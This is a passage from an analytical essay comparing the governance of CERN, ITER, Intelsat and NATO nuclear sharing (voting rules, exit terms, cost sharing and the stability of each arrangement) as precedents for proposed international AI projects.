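| Decision | Who must agree |
|---|---|
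| Ordinary business | A majority of the members voting |
| Annual budget | Two-thirds of the members voting |
| A new accelerator, the scale of contributions, or the choice or dismissal of a director-general | Two-thirds of all members |
| Admitting a new member | Every member |
| Amending the Convention | Every member, in writing |

A member loses its vote if its unpaid contributions exceed the total due from it for the current year and the year before, unless two-thirds of the members let it keep voting. The same majority can expel a member that fails to meet its obligations. The staff may not take instructions from any government, including their own.

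### Nothing to lock up

CERN has little worth stealing, unlike a NATO air base that stored nuclear bombs. Its main machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), fills a ring-shaped tunnel 27 kilometres long and could not be carried off, and CERN publishes its results anyway. A second key, like those used for shared nuclear weapons, would therefore protect nothing. The proposed "CERN for AI" could not rely on this advantage if the resulting model were dangerous.

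Publication also makes it easier for the members to trust each other, because it stops one member from learning something useful at CERN and hiding it from the rest. Someone could still find a military use for CERN's physics. The Convention lets members withhold information from CERN if they think sharing it would harm their security, so Britain and later France could build nuclear weapons at home while belonging to an open laboratory.

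CERN's members mainly share the cost of machines that none of them wants to pay for alone. They also share access to the machines, but researchers from non-member countries can use them too. The United States has never been a member, but its roughly 2,000 researchers are the largest national group at CERN, according to Swissinfo's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* Membership brings a vote, better chances of jobs and contracts, and prestige, which is harder to measure but probably matters a good deal to governments. Costas Fountas, the CERN Council's president, told Swissinfo that the next collider was partly about keeping Europe's lead in the field and attracting the few people who will move anywhere to do the science they want.

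These are fairly weak reasons to keep paying in a bad year. A country that leaves CERN can still read its papers, and some of its physicists will find a way to keep working there.

### Leaving, and threatening to leave

The Convention allowed no withdrawals for its first seven years. Since then, a member that gives notice has been able to leave at the end of the following financial year. Yugoslavia, one of the twelve founders, left in 1961 because of the cost. Spain joined that year, left in 1969, also largely to save money, and came back in 1983. Neither departure did much damage, since the machines stayed in place and the other members could cover the missing share. States that join late must contribute to what the others have already spent on equipment, so a government cannot wait for a machine to be finished and then pay only its running costs.

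Britain was a more serious problem because it paid much more. In 1968 it refused to help build a far larger accelerator, but it changed its mind in 1970. The amended Convention lets members choose which programmes to join, as long as they join at least one basic programme. They normally can't vote on programmes they haven't joined.

By the early 1980s British ministers were again asking whether particle physics was worth the money. In 1985 a committee under the biologist John Kendrew advised that Britain should stay in CERN but spend about a quarter less on the field. The government considered leaving and pressed CERN to cut costs. In response, the CERN Council appointed outside reviewers under the French physicist Anatole Abragam, who reported in 1987 and recommended changes to management and staffing. Britain stayed in CERN. It had one vote, like every other member, but the possibility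 of losing its contribution gave it influence beyond that vote.

### Russia's exit

Russia was an observer at CERN but never a member. Soviet physicists had worked with the laboratory since the 1960s, and the cooperation survived the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status. In December 2023 it decided to let the cooperation agreement with Russia expire, and the agreement ended on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access to CERN. Russians employed elsewhere could stay, including some who had moved to foreign institutes before the agreement ended.

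Supporters of the decision argued that a laboratory founded for peaceful cooperation could not carry on as usual with a state that was attacking its neighbour. Ukraine was an associate member of CERN, and the heads of many Russian universities had publicly endorsed the war. Opponents, including the Science4Peace Forum, a group of physicists, replied that CERN was punishing individual scientists, many of whom opposed the war, and closing a channel that had stayed open through the Cold War. They also said that the Russians' expertise would be hard to replace. Mark Thomson, CERN's director-general since January 2026, told Swissinfo that Russia had made "significant" scientific, financial and engineering contributions, and that he did not know whether or when it might return.

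Opponents of excluding Russia were probably right that it would not shorten the war. The case for exclusion rests on whom CERN should be willing to work with, and the Council weakened that case by keeping its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, which is formally international but gets most of its budget from Russia. Ending the agreement with Russia itself was easy in one respect, because Russia had no vote and CERN only had to let a contract expire.

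### The next collider

CERN expects to retire the Large Hadron Collider in 2041. In Budapest on 22 May 2026, the CERN Council updated its scientific strategy (CERN, 2026) and named the Future Circular Collider, a ring more than three times as long, as the preferred successor. The Council has yet to approve construction and aims to be ready to decide by 2028. Digging could start around 2033, and the machine could run from the later 2040s.

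The first phase would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, or €16 billion. Swissinfo gives the plan for paying:

| Source | Expected contribution |
|---|---|
| CERN's members | About half |
| European Union | €3 billion |
| Private donors | €860 million, already pledged |
| Not yet found | About 4 billion francs |

Fountas (2026) wrote in *Regrouping for success* that the vote in Budapest was unanimous and that the strategic question was settled. But he added that some members had asked for an analysis of other options to satisfy their finance ministries, and the Council did not want to develop those options in parallel. If the money falls short, CERN could build a reduced version with two detectors instead of four, saving about 15%.

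Germany, the largest contributor, doubts that the project is affordable and objects to using the EU budget for it, as WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported in October. Britain plans to cut its particle physics programmes by 30%. Thomson has been touring European capitals to win support. He warned that scaling the project down would send young people a very bad message, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026), a Greek report of the same interview.

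Under the Convention, 17 of the 25 members could approve the collider without Germany. But Germany could then decline to join the programme and owe nothing towards it, so winning the vote would not secure the money for the tunnel. The Council faced much the same problem in June 1994, when 17 of its 19 members were ready to approve the LHC. Germany and Britain held out because they thought France and Switzerland gained most from hosting the laboratory and should pay more. The 17 had well over two-thirds of the votes, but the Council left the decision open until December, when the two host countries had offered extra money.

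The EU's €3 billion depends on an even stricter rule, because every EU government must approve the EU's long-term budget. In late November 2026 EU leaders failed to agree on the budget for 2028 to 2034, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *24 країни ЄС підтримали пропозицію щодо додаткового кредиту Україні на EUR45 млрд*. Some governments wanted to cut another €250 billion from it. Twenty of CERN's members belong to the EU, and one government that could not block the collider in CERN's Council could still hold up a fifth of its funding by refusing to approve the EU budget.

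France and Switzerland also have to accept a very large building site. Residents' groups object to the electricity the machine would use and the 8 million cubic metres of rock CERN would dig out, and one opponent has not ruled out going to the European Court of Human Rights.

CERN has a clear advantage over a national laboratory because no single parliament can cancel one of its machines, although a few large contributors together could probably make one impossible to finish. The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, with construction in Texas well under way, and Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, recalls how sad American physicists still were years later.

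### What ITER's members agreed

ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France meant to show that nuclear fusion can work as a source of energy. Euratom, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the founding treaty in Paris on 21 November 2006. According to a contract in Law Insider's *The ITER Project Clause Samples*, Europe pays almost half of the construction costs and the other six split the rest equally. Europe's share is therefore about 45%, and each of the others pays about 9%.

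ITER's members make about nine-tenths of their construction contributions in components rather than cash. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), each member sets up a Domestic Agency, which orders components from manufacturers and delivers them to the site. The members assigned each component a notional value, so a member gets the same credit for its magnet however much the magnet costs to make.

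The ITER treaty limits who can use the project's intellectual property and for what purpose, although people often describe it as open to all. Members must license their ITER inventions to each other free of charge for publicly funded fusion research. A company that wants to build a commercial fusion plant may have to pay for a licence, though on terms as good as anyone else gets. Firms keep the rights to technology they already owned and have stronger protection for their trade secrets. Outsiders can obtain licences only under rules that all the members have approved.

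No ITER member could give notice of withdrawal for the first ten years, and Euratom, as host, can never withdraw. A member that leaves must still provide its full share of the construction, and if it leaves after the reactor starts running, it must also pay its share of the dismantling costs. CERN's members can avoid future costs much more easily by leaving.

These terms make a formal exit unattractive, but they do not force a legislature to pay on time. Soon after the treaty took effect, Congress cut nearly all ITER funding from the 2008 US budget. The United States remained a member and later resumed its payments.

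### One vessel from two continents

The treaty gave the central ITER Organisation the job of building the reactor, and a European decision in the Official Journal of the European Union (2007) describes this as "full responsibility". In practice the organisation had to assemble parts that it had not bought from companies it did not employ. The vacuum vessel, a ring-shaped steel chamber in which the fusion will take place, shows how this caused delay:

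1. The members divided the vessel's nine sectors between Europe, which took seven, and South Korea, which took two. Each sector weighs about 440 tonnes.
2. The Domestic Agencies hired their own manufacturers. The ITER Organisation set the specifications, but it could not give a factory orders or move work elsewhere without the consent of the members concerned.
3. Manufacture began before the design was complete. A change that helped the project as a whole could cost one member a great deal, and the central organisation had little money of its own to compensate it, so changes took long negotiations.
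4. Europe fell behind, and in 2016 two of its sectors went to South Korea.
5. Workers had to join each sector to magnets and a thermal shield from other suppliers before lowering it into place, so one late sector held up parts that had arrived on time.
6. The first Korean sectors reached France from 2020. Their edges were not accurate enough for the automatic welding equipment, and engineers later found cracks in cooling pipes on the thermal shields. In 2023 they had to lift out a sector they had installed the year before.

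The French nuclear regulator had already blocked the welding in early 2022, partly because it wanted better evidence about radiation shielding. ITER must obey French safety law, so the regulator could halt work on a project that belongs to seven members.

Contributions in kind are only partly to blame for this. The pandemic also closed factories, and nobody had built such a vessel before. Bad workmanship also happens under central control. Nine days after the LHC first ran in September 2008, a faulty electrical connection damaged dozens of its magnets and stopped it for more than a year. But CERN owned the magnets and could repair them from its own budget, so it did not first have to settle which country would pay.

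### The assessment of 2013 and the schedule of 2024

The treaty requires the Council to appoint an independent assessor every two years to examine ITER's management. The 2013 assessment, led by William Madia, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was so critical that its summary soon leaked. It found slow decisions, too many senior managers and poorly aligned interests between the central organisation and the Domestic Agencies. It recommended replacing the director-general quickly.

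Bernard Bigot, a French science administrator, took over in March 2015. He obtained a reserve fund to pay for design changes, as well as a board on which he sat with the heads of the agencies. This at least partly dealt with the third step in the list above, and construction sped up. But the agencies kept their contracts, and the Council could move work between members only if those members agreed.

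| Plan made in | Start of operation | Start of operation with full fusion fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | Later, after preliminary experiments |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

In 2006 CORDIS, the EU's research news service, expected ITER's construction to take ten years and cost about €5 billion. ITER's July 2024 schedule moved the start of operation to 2034, eighteen years after the original date, and added about €5 billion to the cost. ITER's managers point out that the start planned for 2025 was a brief test of an incomplete machine, whereas the reactor should be ready for research in 2034. Their argument is reasonable, since the date for using full fusion fuel slipped by only four years.

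Nobody knows ITER's total cost, because each member pays its own manufacturers in its own currency and need not tell the others the price. ITER has estimated the total at more than €20 billion. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated $65 billion, which ITER disputed.

### What the parts bought

ITER's defenders say that critics compare it with a project that could never have existed. The members wanted their own industries to learn how to make superconducting magnets and precision steelwork on this scale, which they would not have learned by paying a central office in France. Spending at home also wins votes, and American managers regularly tell Congress that more than 80% of the country's ITER money goes to American companies, universities and laboratories. The defenders argue that without this domestic spending, several of the seven members would not have joined, and some would have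 left when the costs rose.

This persuasively explains why governments chose the arrangement. The United States had left an earlier version of ITER in the late 1990s and returned in 2003, so its continued membership was not assured. It is a weaker justification for splitting the construction of a single vessel between two continents. The members could have assigned each country complete systems to build, or provided a larger central budget from the start, and still spent most of the money at home.

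CERN's large detectors are also very complicated and made from parts built around the world, by institutes in dozens of countries that bring their own money. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who spent years observing experiments at CERN, found that physicists ran them largely by discussion and consensus, and that their leaders had little power to give orders. This probably works better for detectors than for reactors because the people who build a detector will also use it, so they delay their own research if their component is late. A steel company that supplies ITER doesn't have this reason to deliver on time, because it gets no data from the reactor.

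### When members disagree

CERN's Council can overrule a minority of its members. A new programme, for example, needs 17 of 25 votes. ITER's seven members must all agree on the largest questions, so any one of them can block a decision. These questions include the total budget, the choice of director-general, changes to how the members divide the costs, and the admission of another member.

On other matters ITER's members try to reach consensus. If they fail, they use weighted voting, as the satellite consortium Intelsat had done from its early years. The weights reflect contributions, so Europe has by far the largest vote, but less than the other six members combined. Decisions about safety and licensing also need Europe's agreement because the reactor is on its territory.

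| Question | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Who can approve the annual budget? | Two-thirds of the members voting | A weighted vote, within a total that all have approved |
| Who can choose the director-general? | Two-thirds of all members | All seven |
| Who can expel a member? | Two-thirds of all members | Nobody |
| Who holds most of the construction money? | CERN | The members' own agencies |

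CERN's Council can settle most disputes by majority vote, although the majority is reluctant to use that power against a country that pays a fifth of the budget. That reluctance makes CERN less different from ITER in practice than on paper. But once CERN has the members' money, its director-general can spend it where the project needs it, while ITER's director-general often has to persuade a member to spend more on a part that the member's own agency controls.

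CERN ended its agreement with Russia over the war in Ukraine. ITER's treaty, however, has no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia could use its vote to block any amendment that would create one. ITER also needed Russian parts for its reactor. In February 2023, a year into the war, a nine-metre magnet from St Petersburg arrived at the site in France.

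## Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

Intelsat sold a service, unlike CERN and ITER, which spend their members' money on research. Its members jointly owned communications satellites, paid to use them and earned a return on the capital they invested. Nineteen governments had signed its founding agreement by the end of 1964, and of these, only the United States had launched a communications satellite.

### Why the United States shared

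Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", traces Intelsat to the space race. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit, and two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites. The satellites were likely to bring a quicker victory, because American engineers were already ahead in that field.

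American officials also wanted to reach developing countries before those countries turned to Moscow, and they doubted that the telephone company AT&T would do it. AT&T carried almost all international calls from the United States, and in the summer of 1960 it told regulators that it planned its own satellite system. It favoured medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so it would have needed many of them and costly ground stations to track them. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator stays over one spot as the Earth turns, so its ground stations can be simpler, and three such satellites can cover most of the world. AT&T had little commercial reason to prefer them, since most of its overseas traffic crossed the Atlantic. The State Department also disliked the idea of a private monopoly negotiating with foreign governments about something so important.

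Washington committed itself to a joint satellite system before consulting its allies, who had not asked for one. But foreign governments had leverage because a telephone call needs a station at each end, and they controlled the stations in their own countries. They also had votes in the international body that allocated radio frequencies. Britain had no such leverage over the American bomb in 1943, because the bomb did not need British help to work.

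### COMSAT

The US *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* authorised a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to build the system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies could own up to half of its shares and elect six of its fifteen directors. No single carrier could vote for more than three candidates, which kept AT&T from dominating the board. The other shareholders elected six directors, and the US president appointed three.

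COMSAT was meant to make a profit, but the government kept considerable control over it. The president supervised its dealings with foreign governments, and NASA launched its satellites at COMSAT's expense. If the secretary of state wanted a link to a particular country in the national interest, regulators had to start proceedings to require one. Some senators still thought the bill gave the State Department too small a role, according to an interview by the COMSAT History Project, and several of them joined a filibuster that lasted weeks.

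In June 1964 COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares. Intelsat's founders expected the whole system to cost that much, so the Americans did not need European money to build it.

### Negotiating with a monopoly

In February 1964 a group of 22 European governments invited the United States and Canada to Rome. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* advised that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the first years, while the United States had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. The department expected the Europeans to accept American management at first if they could be sure it would not be permanent.

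COMSAT preferred to deal with the Europeans one at a time, but they refused. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reported that the British and French governments attached "enormous" political importance to negotiating together. The Americans responded by insisting that Canada, Japan and Australia take part too, as a counterweight.

They also invited the Soviet Union to talk, but Chayes suggested waiting until June, when the European negotiations would be far enough along to make Soviet participation less risky. At Geneva the Soviet delegates objected that the plan based American control on telephone traffic and gave little weight to television. The Americans answered that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland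 to the Department of State*. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 launched a rival system, Intersputnik, which remained small.

### The interim agreements

The founders signed two agreements in Washington, beginning on 20 August 1964. Governments signed the first, and governments or the telecommunications bodies they chose, such as the British Post Office and COMSAT, signed the second, which dealt with money and contracts. Both texts are in *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966).

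The members jointly owned the satellites and the equipment for controlling them. Ground stations remained nationally owned, but each needed approval from an Interim Committee to use the satellites. COMSAT managed the system for the Committee and also cast the American vote on it.

Each member's vote equalled its quota, the percentage of the costs it agreed to pay. The quotas reflected forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic. The formula counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American quota.

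The treaty's annex gave the United States 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Canada had 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2.0%, or 8.5% together. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, probably because someone transposed two digits. The mistake matters because it changes whether the United States could lose its majority. Later members could receive up to 17% of the votes, which would reduce every founder's share in proportion, so the American share could fall to 61.0 × 0.83, or about 50.6%. Starting from 60.1%, it could have fallen to 49.9%.

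The Committee had to try to agree unanimously. If it failed, a simple majority settled routine questions, so the United States could win alone as long as members with another 8.5 votes attended. Fourteen kinds of decision needed wider support, including the type of satellite, the main budgets, large contracts, launches and the price of the service. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5, which meant a total of at least 73.5 at the founding quotas.

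While Intelsat was building its first systems, if the Committee had not settled some of these decisions within sixty days, the required margin for them fell to 8.5. The rule covered early budgets, contracts and launches, and the type of satellite for the first global system.

| Members in favour | Votes | Enough at first (73.5)? | Enough after sixty days (69.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | No | No |
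| United States and Britain | 69.4 | No | No |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | No | Yes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | No | No |

Suppose the Americans wanted to order the first global satellites from a company in California, and every European member objected. If Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the Americans, the four countries would have 69.5 votes, four short of the total required. The Europeans could delay the contract for sixty days, but after that the same four countries would have exactly enough votes to approve it.

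Europe's ability to block decisions also depended on Intelsat staying small. At the start, a united Europe could block any of the fourteen kinds of decision once the sixty-day rule no longer applied, because the other allies had only 8.5 votes to add to the American 61. If new members from outside Europe gained about 4.4% of the votes, the United States could in principle reach the 12.5 margin without European support. Growth also diluted the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, so those three could no longer supply the 8.5 margin alone.

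Most decisions were unanimous, according to Forethought. This is weak evidence that the Europeans were satisfied, since a member that expects to lose has little reason to force a vote. COMSAT also had a large advantage before any vote, because it drafted the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and evaluated the bids for contracts.

The treaty required COMSAT and the Committee to spread contracts among the members roughly in proportion to their quotas, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. American companies usually made better bids. Around 1972, the United States supplied about 52% of Intelsat's capital, while Intelsat spent about 92% of its money there. ITER, by contrast, later guaranteed each member part of the work, which caused serious delays.

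Intelsat's members nevertheless wanted to invest more. Before the 1969 conference, the US government noted that almost all of them had asked for a larger share at some point. A larger share gave a member more votes and more of the return on capital, an incentive to pay that CERN's members lack.

### Rockets and military satellites

Intelsat's members did not pay to develop launchers, and its rules on sharing inventions excluded all technical data about launchers. For satellites, members could use inventions made under Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only to make equipment for Intelsat. This was narrower than the free access to "all inventions, technical data and information" that Forethought describes.

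Control of launches gave the United States influence that did not depend on its votes. Forethought says that a 1965 presidential order banned launching rival communications satellites from the United States. The surviving revision, Rostow's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967), was more flexible, letting officials refuse rockets or critical technology, case by case, to a country that would use them in ways that went against the idea of a single global system. The Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968) called launch services the one area where the United States could protect its commitments to Intelsat.

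France and West Germany tested this policy with Symphonie, a pair of satellites that they began planning in June 1967, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program*. The United States eventually launched both, on condition that their owners did not use them commercially. The American launch monopoly made it possible to impose this condition, but using the monopoly against allies gave them a reason to end it. France now had a strong argument for a European rocket, and Ariane first flew in 1979.

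Military satellites also stayed national, although the Pentagon had first tried to use the shared system. In early 1964 it was negotiating with COMSAT for a large part of the planned system's capacity, which would have saved it from building its own satellites. The European conference called the idea a "political non-starter". Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join a system with half its capacity reserved for the American military.

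Chet Holifield, who had led the congressional tour of NATO's nuclear sites, objected from the other side. He asked President Johnson whether the armed forces should rely for their most sensitive messages on a company that had to pay dividends and satisfy foreign partners. The Pentagon built its own system. Under the 1967 policy, the United States encouraged selected allies to use that system instead of developing their own, which gave them service but no share of ownership.

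### From American control to a 40% cap

Early Bird, the first Intelsat satellite, was launched in April 1965. It could carry up to 240 telephone channels, according to a note to Johnson's *Statement by the President Giving Highlights of His Report on Communications Satellites*. By July 1969 Intelsat covered the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Forethought treats this as proof that a multilateral project can build a strategically important technology. Intelsat's record is good evidence that sharing a project need not cause long delays, although COMSAT had ordered Early Bird before Intelsat existed, and one country, the United States, made most of the important technical choices.

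The Europeans had accepted those terms because the United States promised to renegotiate them. Permanent arrangements were due by 1 January 1970, but the interim ones would stay in force until they were replaced, so the United States gained from every delay. Talks began in Washington in February 1969. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, and the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) opened for signature on 20 August 1971. It took effect in February 1973, about three years late.

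| Question | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible American vote | 61%, falling to about 50.6% | 40% |
| Who managed the system | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, fully from 1979 |
| Who could block a major decision | The United States alone | A governor with over a third of the votes, if at least three others agreed |
| Separate regional systems | Contrary to the plan for a single system | Allowed after consultation |

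A Board of Governors with weighted votes now ran Intelsat, and an Assembly gave each government one vote on broader policy. A major decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40% of the votes, the United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority, but it needed three other governors to join it to be sure of stopping a decision.

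Members that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat about whether the new system would be technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether it would do Intelsat significant economic harm. Intelsat's findings were only recommendations.

The United States gave up its veto and COMSAT's management of Intelsat largely as it had promised. By then it had already made the decisions it cared about most, including the choice of satellites that stayed over one spot. The promise was also in a published treaty, unlike Roosevelt's promise to Churchill, and the United States still needed other countries' ground stations. These conditions made the promise easier to keep than it would have been if the United States had expected its early control to give it a permanent lead.

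### Cables, rivals and privatisation

Canada had a domestic communications satellite by 1972 and the United States by 1974. European governments set up Eutelsat, whose regional service began in the early 1980s, and Arab governments set up Arabsat. These countries still owned part of Intelsat while they moved some of their traffic to these systems.

Intelsat charged everyone the same rate for the same service, so its income from the Atlantic, where routes were busiest, helped to pay for quieter routes to poor countries. Competition threatened this arrangement because a private company could undercut Intelsat by serving only the Atlantic. In 1984 President Reagan decided to allow American competitors, using a clause of the 1962 Act that permitted other systems in the national interest.

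The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988 and could carry about 40,000 calls at once. Cables soon took most of the telephone traffic between rich countries, leaving satellites with broadcasting and the places that cables did not reach. By then Intelsat had more than a hundred members, and they found it hard to respond quickly. Some of their telephone companies had also invested in the cables.

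Forethought argues that rich countries stopped supporting Intelsat because competition was forcing it to cut prices, and the equal-rate rule passed those cuts on to poor countries, which would otherwise have paid much more. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to pay for influence in those countries. Commercial rivals complained that Intelsat enjoyed treaty privileges and immunities while competing with them. The Senate Commerce Committee (1999) cited "extraordinary technological and market changes" since 1962 to justify a bill to promote privatisation.

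In 1998 Intelsat moved five satellites to a new Dutch company, New Skies, which would compete with it. Congress passed a law in 2000 that threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to American customers unless it became a private company. The United States no longer had a majority of the votes, but it still had one of the largest markets. In July 2001 Intelsat's members turned their investments into shares in a private company. They kept a small intergovernmental body to check that the company continued to serve poor and remote countries. SES, a satellite company from Luxembourg, bought Intelsat in July 2025.

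## What kept the arrangements stable

Intelsat lasted 37 years as a jointly owned body, while Britain's veto over the American bomb lasted less than five. To compare such different arrangements, it helps to define stability in a way that anyone can check against the record. An arrangement counts as stable if it meets four conditions:

- Nobody uses the shared asset without authority.
- Nobody seizes it.
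- The other members do not force anyone out.
- The members change the terms by agreement.

An arrangement can meet all four conditions and still perform badly. ITER meets them but is eighteen years behind its original schedule. The last condition requires judgement, because a weak partner may agree to almost anything. Britain agreed to give up its veto in 1948, when it needed American aid.

| Arrangement | Dominant partner | Place of the asset | Who holds a veto | What backs the veto | Cost of leaving | Outcome |
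|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec consent clause, 1943–48 | United States | United States | Both countries, on paper | A secret promise | For Britain, loss of information | Terms changed under pressure |
| American weapons for NATO allies, since the 1950s | United States | Allied bases | United States; hosts over their own aircraft | Custodians and coded locks; the hosts' pilots | Strained relations | Mostly stable, but Jupiters withdrawn without asking the hosts |
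| Polaris and Trident, since 1963 | United States | British submarines | Britain over firing; United States over supply | British crews; American factories | For Britain, developing its own missiles | Stable |
| Soviet warheads in Ukraine, 1991–96 | Russia | Ukraine | Ukraine, on paper | Little beyond control of the ground | Isolation if Ukraine kept them | Ended by agreement, under pressure |
| Euratom, since 1958 | None | Companies' plants | Supply Agency over contracts | Courts | New inspections and supply agreements | Britain left on agreed terms |
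| CERN, since 1954 | None | Switzerland and France | No single member on most questions | Voting rules | Low | Stable; Spain left and came back |
| ITER, since 2007 | None | France | Every member on the largest questions | Treaty, and control of the parts | A full share of construction | Stable but very late |
| Intelsat, 1964–2001 | United States at first | Orbit | United States until 1973, then groups of members | Votes; at first, American rockets | Loss of a share in the system | Renegotiated, later privatised under American pressure |

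No arrangement in the table had a known seizure or unauthorised use of a weapon, and none expelled a full member. They differ mainly in how their terms changed. Comparing them can therefore help explain why some bargains lasted longer than others, but it reveals little about what prevents a seizure, because there is no known seizure to compare with.

### A dominant partner with little to lose

The United States could share its bombs in Europe without giving up much because it had thousands of others. The Quebec clause covered every American bomb, so the British veto could have prevented the United States from using any of them. American officials got rid of the veto once they had enough leverage.

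CERN has lasted since 1954 without a dominant partner, so an arrangement can be stable without one. Where there is one, stability seems to depend a good deal on how much that partner gives up. If it gives up little by sharing, it may also lose little by ending the arrangement. Kennedy could trade away the Jupiter missiles partly because submarines could take over their targets.

### A veto backed by hardware

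Britain has kept control over firing its submarine missiles since 1968, probably because British crews physically hold them at sea. The Quebec veto had no such physical backing.

Italy is a harder case for this explanation. Majnemer notes that only the Jupiters needed physical keys from both Italian and American personnel. Italy's veto over the other American weapons on its soil existed only on paper. Yet the Jupiters were gone by 1963, while American bombs remain at Ghedi and Aviano. The Italian key could block a launch, but it couldn't keep the Americans from withdrawing the missiles.

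Hardware also cannot explain why allies behaved well in the early 1960s. Before the coded locks arrived, allied pilots could have taken off with American bombs, but none did, presumably because their governments saw nothing to gain from it.

### A common enemy

Fear of the Soviet Union gave NATO hosts and the United States the same reason to keep the bombs safe and ready. The loss of a common enemy may explain why the wartime partnership with Britain began to break down soon after Japan surrendered, but it doesn't explain why Britain lost its veto in January 1948, when the Soviet Union was already a common enemy of both countries.

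NATO's record is also mixed. American custodians recovered their bombs in 1974 while Greece and Turkey were close to war. When the Cold War ended, the United States removed most of its nuclear weapons from Europe but kept the sharing arrangement, so a common enemy seems to explain the number of weapons better than it explains the survival of the agreements.

### Idle assets and slow technical change

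A nuclear bomb can deter an attack without leaving its vault. So NATO's governments have never had to decide whether a particular war justified using one, which is the question most likely to divide them.

A satellite earns nothing while idle, so Intelsat's members had to keep agreeing on prices, contracts and launches. They managed this for decades, probably because they were mostly arguing about money, which they could divide. Governments cannot compromise in that way over whether to fire a nuclear weapon, or undo the decision afterward. NATO therefore benefited much more from not having to decide than Intelsat would have.

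Slow technical change also helped. The B61 bomb entered service in 1968 and a modernised version is still in European vaults, so officials have had more than half a century to correct the procedures around it. But around 1960, when the practice of putting complete weapons on allied aircraft was new, commanders did so before Congress or the State Department knew what it involved. New technology, in the form of fibre-optic cables, later did much to end Intelsat.

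But rapid change can also strengthen an arrangement, because the speed of a new technology matters less than which partner it helps. Kennedy ordered coded locks only sixteen months after the Holifield report reached him, and they gave the United States firmer control over weapons when it was in danger of losing that control.

### Leaving the hardest decision vague

For most of the Cold War, NATO had no clear rule on who could authorise nuclear use, and Majnemer observes that deterrence and the alliance held. This vagueness let each government describe the arrangement differently at home. In January 1963 Lester Pearson, then Canada's opposition leader, told Canadians that an American finger would be on the trigger but a Canadian one on the safety catch. The agreement he later signed as prime minister promised consultation "where practical". Canada's military had objected to requiring two keys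 for air defence weapons, which crews would fire only when Soviet bombers were already overhead.

The July crisis of 1914 is the standard example of ambiguity doing harm. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, would neither promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral nor guarantee help to France and Russia. Benson notes in *Constructing International Security* that many people have blamed this ambiguity for the war. Vagueness also harmed the atomic partnership when Truman and Attlee discovered they meant different things by "full and effective cooperation".

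These cases differ in how soon someone had to act on the vague words. British scientists wanted plant designs within months of the 1945 statement, and Grey had to act within days. NATO's formula has survived for decades without anyone having to apply it. Voters may not tolerate vague wording even when no one has to apply it. Majnemer writes that criticism in Parliament of the vague understanding on American bases pushed the British government to negotiate the more detailed procedure of 1958.

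### Clauses for leaving and renegotiating

Governments can also deal with an uncertain future by agreeing in advance when to renegotiate. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 international agreements and argues that their exit clauses, time limits and provisions for renegotiation are largely rational responses to uncertainty. A government that doesn't know who will gain most from a treaty risks less by signing if it can leave or renegotiate later.

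When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons could not tell what they would lose by forgoing them. The treaty therefore ran for 25 years before its members had to decide whether to continue, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Britain and the United States similarly removed the expiry date from part of their Mutual Defence Agreement in 2024, after decades of renewals.

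Intelsat's promised renegotiation, which made early American control acceptable to the Europeans, also supports her argument. The Quebec Agreement had no such provision.

ITER fits less well. It has kept all its members under a treaty that makes leaving very expensive. But some members may be staying despite being unhappy, and they can show it in other ways, such as paying late.

### Did sharing keep allies from building bombs?

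One of the main arguments for nuclear sharing was that it would keep allies from building their own bombs. Researchers typically test this statistically by treating each country in each year as one observation and checking whether countries with a guarantee, or with foreign nuclear weapons on their soil, sought their own bombs less often than otherwise similar countries. In their introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) wrote that there was little systematic evidence that nuclear postures and policies had a meaningful effect on the spread of nuclear weapons.

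Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) compared three kinds of commitment and found:

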